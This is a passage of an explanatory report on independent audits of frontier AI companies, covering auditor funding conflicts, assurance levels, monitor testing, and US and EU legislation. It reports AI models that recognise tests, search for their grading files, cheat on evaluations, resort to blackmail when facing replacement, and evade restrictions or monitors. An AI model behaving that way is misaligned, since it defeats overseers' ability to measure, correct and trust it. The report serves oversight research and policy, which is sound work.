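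Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor the regulator can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed fee. Having the company pay may be fairly harmless if it can't choose the auditor or set the fee.

### Enron's auditor and the credit raters

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud at Enron. A strict audit could have cost Andersen both its auditing and consulting work. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

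Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The law also restricted what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies continued to hire and pay their auditors. The law most resembles the repeat checks among Gujarat's four changes, because it gave auditors someone to fear besides their clients.

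Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Changing who pays the auditor wouldn't fix another problem they warn about, which is that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, partly because auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, offer a cleaner test of the effect of payment because one of them changed who it charged. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

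Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's, but afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, and only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The increase was small, but it saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974 dollars.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that issuers share more information with agencies they pay. If so, S&P's ratings may have been too low before it switched to charging issuers, and the higher ratings afterward may have been more accurate. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, since a close relationship with a company can give them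 better evidence but also a reason to be lenient.

The ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis are harder to defend. A US government inquiry called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. A Senate panel also blamed the agencies, and S&P responded that, like many others, it hadn't foreseen how fast and how far the housing market would fall. That is probably part of the explanation. But Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams inside a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Poor forecasting alone doesn't easily explain that difference.

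The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act did little to stop issuers from paying for their ratings, according to Banker & Tradesman. The Senate panel suggested that the SEC rank the rating agencies by accuracy, an idea similar to Gujarat's accuracy bonus. This could work for ratings because they can eventually be checked against whether the bonds defaulted.

Having investors pay for credit ratings wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to look safe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor paying them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating.

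### A third party that missed the fraud

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organizations. Koivula and Tlaie present TÜV as a model for AI. But TÜV Rheinland, one of the modern TÜV organizations, is also a warning about what a third party can miss.

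EU rules required the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have an outside certifier, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it could have detected the fraud by making surprise visits, testing implants and reading PIP's business records, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do any of these things but couldn't ignore evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages. A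 French court had already held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts had not.

The fault lay mainly in the scope of the audit. TÜV Rheinland had to check PIP's quality control system, and a manufacturer can keep tidy records while using the wrong silicone. An auditor chosen at random and paid from a pool would probably have missed the fraud too if it had done the same job. More powers wouldn't have helped much without a duty to use them. Pay may have contributed indirectly, because manufacturers chose their certifiers, and one that insisted on surprise visits might have lost customers.

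In the same way, an auditor could confirm that an AI company followed its own safety framework without ever testing a model.

### Five ways to pay

Whoever pays an auditor gains some leverage over them. Brundage and colleagues considered several ways of paying AI auditors but recommended none, because there is so little evidence about which works best.

| Source of money | Who gains leverage | How they could use it |
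|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The company under review | Hire someone else next time |
| Industry levy | Whoever runs the fund, and large contributors if they can leave | Pick gentle evaluators or narrow the tests |
| Public funding | The government | Cut the budget or steer tests towards its own priorities |
| Philanthropy | The donors | Stop giving, or fund work only on the risks that worry them |
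| Insurer | The insurer | Look only for losses it would have to cover |

Having the company pay the auditor directly is the easiest arrangement and has the worst record. A promise like OpenAI's, that payment never depends on the results, probably wouldn't have fixed Gujarat's audits. The factories didn't need to pay extra for a good result, because auditors with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

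Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay a levy of perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. On the figures they used in 2025, each top company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. This proposal comes closest to what Gujarat did, but the fund might be too small to matter. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture, and evaluators will notice that most of the money is outside the fund. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to start the fund. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked a report could stop paying.

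Public money funds one of the largest teams of evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute, which Brundage and colleagues report has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A government institute doesn't need to please an AI company to pay salaries, but it does need to please ministers, who may be seeking investment from the same company. Philanthropic funding lets METR refuse payment for its evaluations. Koivula and Tlaie call such funding unpredictable and too small for the whole field. Donors may also have their own ties to AI companies.

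Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a good reason to want accurate answers. This incentive works well for robotaxis, which have many small crashes and ordinary claims, and insurers already fund the institute that led the main outside study of Waymo. It works less well for an AI disaster that could bankrupt the insurer. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has little financial reason to care whether the damage would be $1 billion or $100 billion. The AI company could also shop for an undemanding insurer, as it could for an auditor. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators or for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in more auditing, even if their proposals are sensible.

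Evaluators such as METR depend on the AI company for access to its unreleased models, no matter who pays them. Having an outside body choose the evaluator would help only if the company also had to give that evaluator access.

The Gujarat system would be easier to copy for robotaxis. A state could charge each company a fixed fee per mile, use the money to hire a randomly chosen auditor, and have a second firm recheck a fifth of the odometer readings and crash classifications. Many firms could learn to do that work.

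### Shares, jobs and a small field

Evaluators can also have personal reasons to be lenient with a company. Many of the people with the right skills come from AI companies, and some still own shares in them. If an evaluator holds $1 million of a company's shares and her report lowers their value by 5%, she loses $50,000. She could sell the shares first, but Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often have to wait before they can sell. Until then, she could disclose the holding and work on other companies' models, though a harsh report on a competitor might raise the value of her shares.

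Job moves create a similar problem. An evaluator who hopes to work at an AI company won't want to embarrass it, and one who has just left may be judging her former team's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between evaluators and AI companies in either direction. But someone who recently left a company may know better than anyone where its tests are weak, and a long cooling-off period would keep evaluators from using that knowledge while it is current.

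The field is so small that one engagement can occupy much of an auditor's staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced AI, with roughly 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research. If Apollo is still about that size, the six people it is sending to OpenAI for four months are around a third of its staff. An organization that commits that much of its staff to one company would find it hard to walk away over a dispute, whoever pays their salaries.

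Random assignment also needs enough qualified candidates. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. AI evaluators specialize, so a random draw could assign SecureBio's biologists to test whether a model is scheming. Changing evaluators often would also waste scarce time, since an evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. For AI, an outside body could choose from a short list of suitable evaluators and appoint one for several years at a fixed fee, under a contract the company can't end early.

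Repeat checks would need fewer people. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, so the first would have to work as though any test might be checked. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder. A college can check a report on a factory's wastewater by measuring the water again, but there is no measurement to settle a disagreement between two experts about whether a model could replace a leading weapons scientist.

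## What must an auditor be able to see and publish?

An auditor with no ties to a company can still reach the wrong conclusion if it examines the wrong things. TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of PIP, a breast implant manufacturer, while PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of AI audits in which what an auditor may conclude depends on what it has seen. An auditor that spends three weeks testing one model could report on that model but say very little about the company.

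### What the audit covers

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft or tampering, and harms from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence. The evidence would come from the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. For example, an auditor would want to know who can stop a launch and whether anyone has done so.

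A narrower audit can be accurate and still mislead people. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected, while its engineers use a stronger model with fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's code. The company may also give the chatbot a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it when a user splits it into harmless-looking questions. If the company stores the model carelessly, a thief can copy it and run it without the safeguards the auditor examined.

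### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels the auditor sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
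| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
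| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and they give a single estimate for the top two levels.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might include, for example, any company that had released a system within three months of the best in the past year. They don't yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone, but they want the leading companies to start trials. They think AAL-4 might eventually be necessary for something like a safety agreement between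 the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

In January, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

AAL-1 is a low bar because its auditors accept most of what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of AAL-1. METR's newer agreement with Anthropic seems to go well beyond that level, since it gives METR access similar to an employee's. METR also takes no payment from the company, which is a requirement at AAL-3. But an AAL-3 auditor must also be able to follow all the company's major training runs and deployments, which would be difficult for six people.

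### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company says its model showed no dangerous behaviour in internal use. It reports that staff ran the model 2 million times over three months, an automated monitor flagged 400 of those runs, and the safety team judged all 400 harmless.

At AAL-1, the auditor can spend a few weeks giving the model tasks like the ones staff gave it, to see whether it tries to get around a restriction. The auditor can also read the model's written reasoning, review the company's description of the monitor, and interview a few key people, but doesn't get the records of the 2 million runs. An honest auditor would report that it found no sign of dangerous behaviour in three weeks of testing, and that the company says it found none in three months. The three-month finding is still the company's own claim, even though it appears in the auditor's report.

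Even the sample of records that AAL-2 would provide might not reveal dangerous runs. If one in 10,000 of the 2 million runs was dangerous, there were 200 dangerous runs. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have about a 90% chance of missing all of them, and would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

An AAL-4 auditor starts from the assumption that the company may be lying. It would have to do roughly the following:

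1. Find every model that ran. The auditor compares the work done by the company's chips with the work its records explain. If the chips ran for 100 million hours and the records cover 97 million, the other 3 million could be repairs and idle time, or a model nobody mentioned.
2. Make sure the records are complete. The company's systems log every run in a form that reveals later changes. Inspectors arrive unannounced and check hardware for tampering, and employees can earn a reward for reporting anything missing.
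3. Test the monitor. The auditor secretly plants 100 dangerous runs. If the monitor flags only 60, the company's 400 flags leave a lot unexplained.
4. Judge the runs again. A separate team reviews the flagged runs and a large sample of the others, using a definition of "dangerous" that it wrote down beforehand.

The auditor could then say that no behaviour meeting that definition occurred on the company's computers in those three months, even if the company had tried to hide it. Nobody can do all this yet. In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 infeasible.

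The audit's result would still depend heavily on how the company defines "dangerous". A company could decide that messages between supposedly isolated agents, like those OpenAI noticed in May, don't count. It could then pass an AAL-4 audit even if its agents attacked somebody a few weeks later.

### Apollo's principles

On 30 September 2026, Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which centre on testing particular claims and reporting the results publicly. A test can show that a claim such as "the monitor catches attempts to disable it" is false, whereas an evaluator invited to look around might report only that "we reviewed the company's safeguards", which no finding about the safeguards could contradict. Readers also learn exactly which claim the evaluator tested.

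The day before, Apollo had argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo names four claims to test but gives Apollo much less access than employees have, as critics complained to NPR.

An audit that tests only stated claims can miss problems outside them, and a company that helps choose the claims can leave out any it expects to fail. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen an investigation when they find something new. An auditor can do both by testing the agreed claims first and keeping some time for questions the company didn't choose.

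### Checking the method, repeating the test, running a different one

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways for an outsider to check a company's test, and they catch different mistakes.

A reviewer can check a test's method without running the test. For example, the reviewer might notice that a model could do well on a quiz about viruses without being able to help anyone grow one, or that a hacking exercise might mostly reward skill at puzzles. This kind of review is most useful early, while the company can still change the test, but it won't reveal a bug in the software that ran the test.

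Repeating the test can reveal the bug and can show whether the score depends on small changes in the wording of the questions. But the outsider needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact questions and the scoring rules. Models also give different answers each time, so if 80 out of 100 counts as dangerous and the company reported 78, a rerun could score 81 by chance. The Forum says outsiders usually repeat only the results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. That saves money, but a company that reports a score well below the threshold will rarely face a rerun.

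Running a different test protects against a bad choice of test. Volkswagen's cars passed the standard laboratory test, and researchers found the excess pollution only by driving them on the road. Two different methods giving the same answer is better evidence than one method giving it twice. If they disagree, it can be hard to tell why, since the outsider's test may be the worse one. The Forum acknowledges that evaluators' methods vary in quality and that few people have the right skills.

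The Forum also describes a broader review of how the company got from its results to its decision. A reviewer might notice that the company treated a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. At Boeing, a reviewer could have asked why the company assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. The weakness of such a review is that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

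### What DeepMind's reviewers had to work with

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review of the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

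The reviewers had the published argument, DeepMind's safety framework and the model card (a short public document about the model). DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the review started, and it had a chance to comment on the reviewers' draft. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and found it unusually explicit about its reasoning.

They lacked some basic information about what the case covered:

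- They didn't know whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it as research.
- DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in it, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
- They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards.
- The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

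The reviewers also had no list of the hazards DeepMind had considered, no estimate of the risk that remained, and no details of how people would supervise the model. DeepMind may have had all of these documents, but the reviewers couldn't know, so they spent much of their time building their own versions.

Most of these gaps would be easy to fill. DeepMind could define severe harm in a sentence without revealing a trade secret. Barrett and colleagues say reviewers should ideally be able to run tests themselves, but can do useful work without access to the model. At a minimum, reviewers would need typical logs, monitor output, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the safeguards were switched on.

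### The objections

Companies worry about trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several of them could carry ideas from one to another, even by accident. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders should therefore get only the minimum information they need. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. The two sides also want different things from an audit. Confirming one test score takes a few files, whereas ruling out an undisclosed model means seeing nearly everything. A company that provides only the minimum can't reasonably expect the auditor to say nothing is missing.

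Security is a better reason for caution. Every additional person with access is another target for spies, and a stolen model can't be recalled. At least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. They suggest running background checks and dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors so that no one person sees it all. Auditors can also work on the company's own monitored computers so that the model stays where it is.

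The most useful evidence also raises the greatest privacy concerns. Records of internal use may contain employees' conversations and customers' data, and the law may limit who can read them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI summarise documents and remove sensitive details. That could work, but if the company's own model writes the summaries, the auditor will be relying on the system it is supposed to check.

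Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies, though a small developer could find even AAL-1 expensive. The money Anthropic plans to spend on its work with Accenture would pay for about 200 audits a year at the lowest AAL-2 price. Finding enough skilled people is harder than finding the money. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of comments on one published argument.

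Delay is a harder objection to answer, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different speeds. An auditor might review a company's culture and decision-making once a year, examine each major release or incident as it happens, and monitor the running systems automatically. Its approval would lapse when something important changed. The auditor wouldn't have to start from scratch with every model, but someone would still have to decide which changes are important, and there is no agreed rule for that.

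### When the tests are too weak

The most serious objection is that today's tests can't support a strong safety claim, no matter who runs them. Barrett and colleagues note that when a system could cause severe harm, engineers usually want the chance of failure to be around one in a billion. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, an auditor would need about 3 billion trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use. Behavioural tests also can't easily distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and didn't use it.

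Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported signs of this in 1% to 2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. When researchers reduced models' awareness of being tested, covert harmful behaviour increased, so a model may do well partly because it suspects a test. Hobbhahn runs Apollo, which sells expertise in this kind of problem, but METR had similar trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

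Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes criticism from the UK's AI Security Institute that studies of scheming often lack clear hypotheses and control groups. The institute criticized, among others, an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's researchers replied that the study was a stress test, that they had said so prominently, and that the models could always have chosen to accept being replaced. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, thought the criticism unfairly grouped more careful work with the rest.

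Some of the weaknesses can be fixed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test an agent that works on its own for hours. Control groups would also help. Deeper access would let auditors study what a model did in real use, when it had less reason to suspect a test, and how its training might have rewarded bad behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without such access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify claims about whether people can keep control of AI.

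But access can't replace a science of testing that doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues accept that, even at AAL-3, the best methods for making models behave as intended may have unknown flaws. An auditor must therefore be free to say that nobody can currently tell whether a claim is true. That may be the most useful thing the auditor could publish, even though the company would prefer a pass.

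### Checking without full disclosure

Companies and auditors can narrow some of these disputes by changing how the auditor sees the evidence.

An AI auditor could study confidential files inside the company's offices and report only its conclusions, as a separate team may do in a "clean room" when one company considers buying another. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can also hide the auditor's questions from the company and the model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, though as of January it had worked only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

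A company can seal its records by running each day's log through a formula that produces a short code and giving the code to the auditor. The code doesn't reveal the log. If the auditor asks in August to see the log for 12 May, they can run the formula on it and compare the codes. Changing even one character of the log would almost certainly produce a different code, so the auditor can detect whether the company rewrote its records after an incident, but not whether it left something out of the log on 12 May.

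A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a statement about secret data without showing the data. A company might use one to prove that the model it sells is the one the auditor tested. These proofs still take too much computing power to be practical for the largest models.

Barrett and colleagues want companies to disclose when they have withheld evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A company might note that it removed the results of its monitor test, that its third claim depends on them, and that the auditor has seen them. Readers then know which claim to trust less. Without the note, they might not realise that the claim was missing any support.

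An auditor can also draw conclusions from a refusal, because it knows exactly which files it asked for. The public usually can't treat missing evidence as bad news, because it doesn't know what the company has. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

### What the auditor should publish

A finding of "no dangerous behaviour" could come from an afternoon of testing or a year inside the company. *Audit Cards (2025)*, a paper based on a survey of 28 earlier works, lists six things readers need to know: who the auditor was, what it examined, how it examined it, what access it had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. A company could put all of this in its system card.

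Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor state the assurance level, anything the audit excluded and why, the reasons for its conclusions, and its recommendations. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. That statement matters when the company writes the summary, because a busy reader may read nothing else.

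The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections published so that readers can see what it asked the auditor to change. They would send disputes over redactions to an arbitrator, which is better than letting the company's lawyers decide.

### A remedy for each role

Taking one of the four roles away from a company doesn't fix the problems caused by the roles it keeps. Gujarat's factories, for instance, lost control over choosing and paying their auditors, but the researchers still thought repeat checks were essential.

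| Role | Remedy | How it helps | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Registered methods | The company or auditor records the test and the pass mark before seeing any results, as in drug trials | A badly chosen test, or a private trial run before registration |
| Subject | Independent data collection | The auditor takes its own measurements and draws its own samples from the logs | Systems the auditor doesn't know about, and models that behave differently when tested |
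| Funder | Separate funding | The auditor doesn't need to please the company to get paid | The company's control over access, and personal ties between auditors and staff |
| Gatekeeper | Publication rights | The auditor can report bad results and say what the company withheld | Evidence the auditor never saw, and redacted evidence that readers can't check |

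## Does any law require an outside check?

Companies could adopt all of these remedies voluntarily, but they could drop them just as easily. As of early December 2026, few laws require them. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI developers starting in 2028. California and New York make companies publish safety plans and report incidents, but don't require anyone outside the company to check them. The European Union can test a model itself if it sees a reason to. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which has the most detailed plan for routine outside checks, hasn't passed.

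| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | No, but the EU can test a model itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | No |
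| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Yes, an annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies promise one |

### Europe

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations could do so. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, and reduce the risks it finds, but it may do all of this testing itself. The Act also lets most makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own compliance once the rules for those systems apply.

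The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing is voluntary and Meta declined. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. Each company chooses its evaluators and must give them adequate access, information and time.

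A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. Anthropic made a similar argument when it judged Claude Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. One such comparison is reasonable, but a company that makes several in a row could release a much more capable model without a new outside test.

The other exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Companies could use this exception often because so few evaluators are available, and they also judge who is qualified.

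Evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The Commission has had stronger powers of its own since August 2026. It can demand documents. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The company doesn't choose the evaluator, but an evaluation happens only if the Commission decides to investigate.

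### The states

California's SB 53 covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check whether those statements are true.

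New York's RAISE Act is similar. Companies must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent policy, singles out Illinois as the state that requires safety audits. Under that state's SB 315, companies can therefore fail an audit as well as a paperwork test, though none will have to produce an audit for at least another year.

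Two California bills dealt with who may do the checking. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI companies and given certified companies a defense against some injury lawsuits. California has since enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, but it is unclear from the firm's brief description how much of either bill survived. A register helps companies that want a competent auditor but doesn't require any company to hire one.

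### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to have an annual audit. The very largest would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

| | Annual audit | Licensed verifier |
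|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who chooses the checker | The company | The company, from those with a license |
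| Payment | The company can pay, but not according to the result | Commerce would write rules on funding and conflicts of interest |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, though the company can ban copying and note-taking | Everything reasonably necessary, with only narrow restrictions |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same, but Commerce gets the full report when the company does |
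| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

The annual audit has the same weakness as TÜV Rheinland's audit of the breast implant maker, because a company can follow its own framework and still be unsafe. The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. It would also look at the models a company uses internally, where several of the summer's incidents began.

Some of the terms are better than those most evaluators get now. A company couldn't edit the verifier's report before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any important limit on access, so a verifier who asked for training logs and didn't get them would have to say so. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

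The public would see less. The company would write the summary and choose the redactions, though it would have to explain them. Federal or participating state officials could ask Commerce to review a redaction they considered too broad, but an outside researcher couldn't. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, so a journalist couldn't get the full version from Commerce.

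### How safe is acceptable?

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, which is less than the benefits, so a verifier could find the safeguards adequate. Many people wouldn't accept that risk, whatever the benefits. The verifier would also need to estimate the benefits, and the company would have the best data on them and a strong incentive to be optimistic.

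Anyone applying this standard also has to measure the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The bill lets each verifier choose its own methods, subject to Commerce's approval. Verifiers can therefore improve their methods without waiting for Congress, but two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

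### After a bad report

Suppose a verifier finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to get around restrictions, and recommends fixing the monitoring before the next release. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough, and Commerce would receive the verifier's opinion.

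As introduced, the bill wouldn't automatically stop a release if the company's plan was inadequate. It is much clearer that companies must answer criticism than that they must act on it. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing access or misleading the government, but they don't directly cover ignoring a recommendation. Commerce might still add stronger requirements when it wrote the detailed rules, and a company would dislike publishing a bad report.

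Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026).

The bill is much stricter about imminent catastrophic risks. A verifier who found one would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the company could challenge either. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

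Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made as the work happens and truly independent verification. The bill requires companies and verifiers to keep the material supporting each assessment for five years, but that wouldn't help much if a team never recorded why it stopped running a test.

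### Where the bill stands

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be introduced again.

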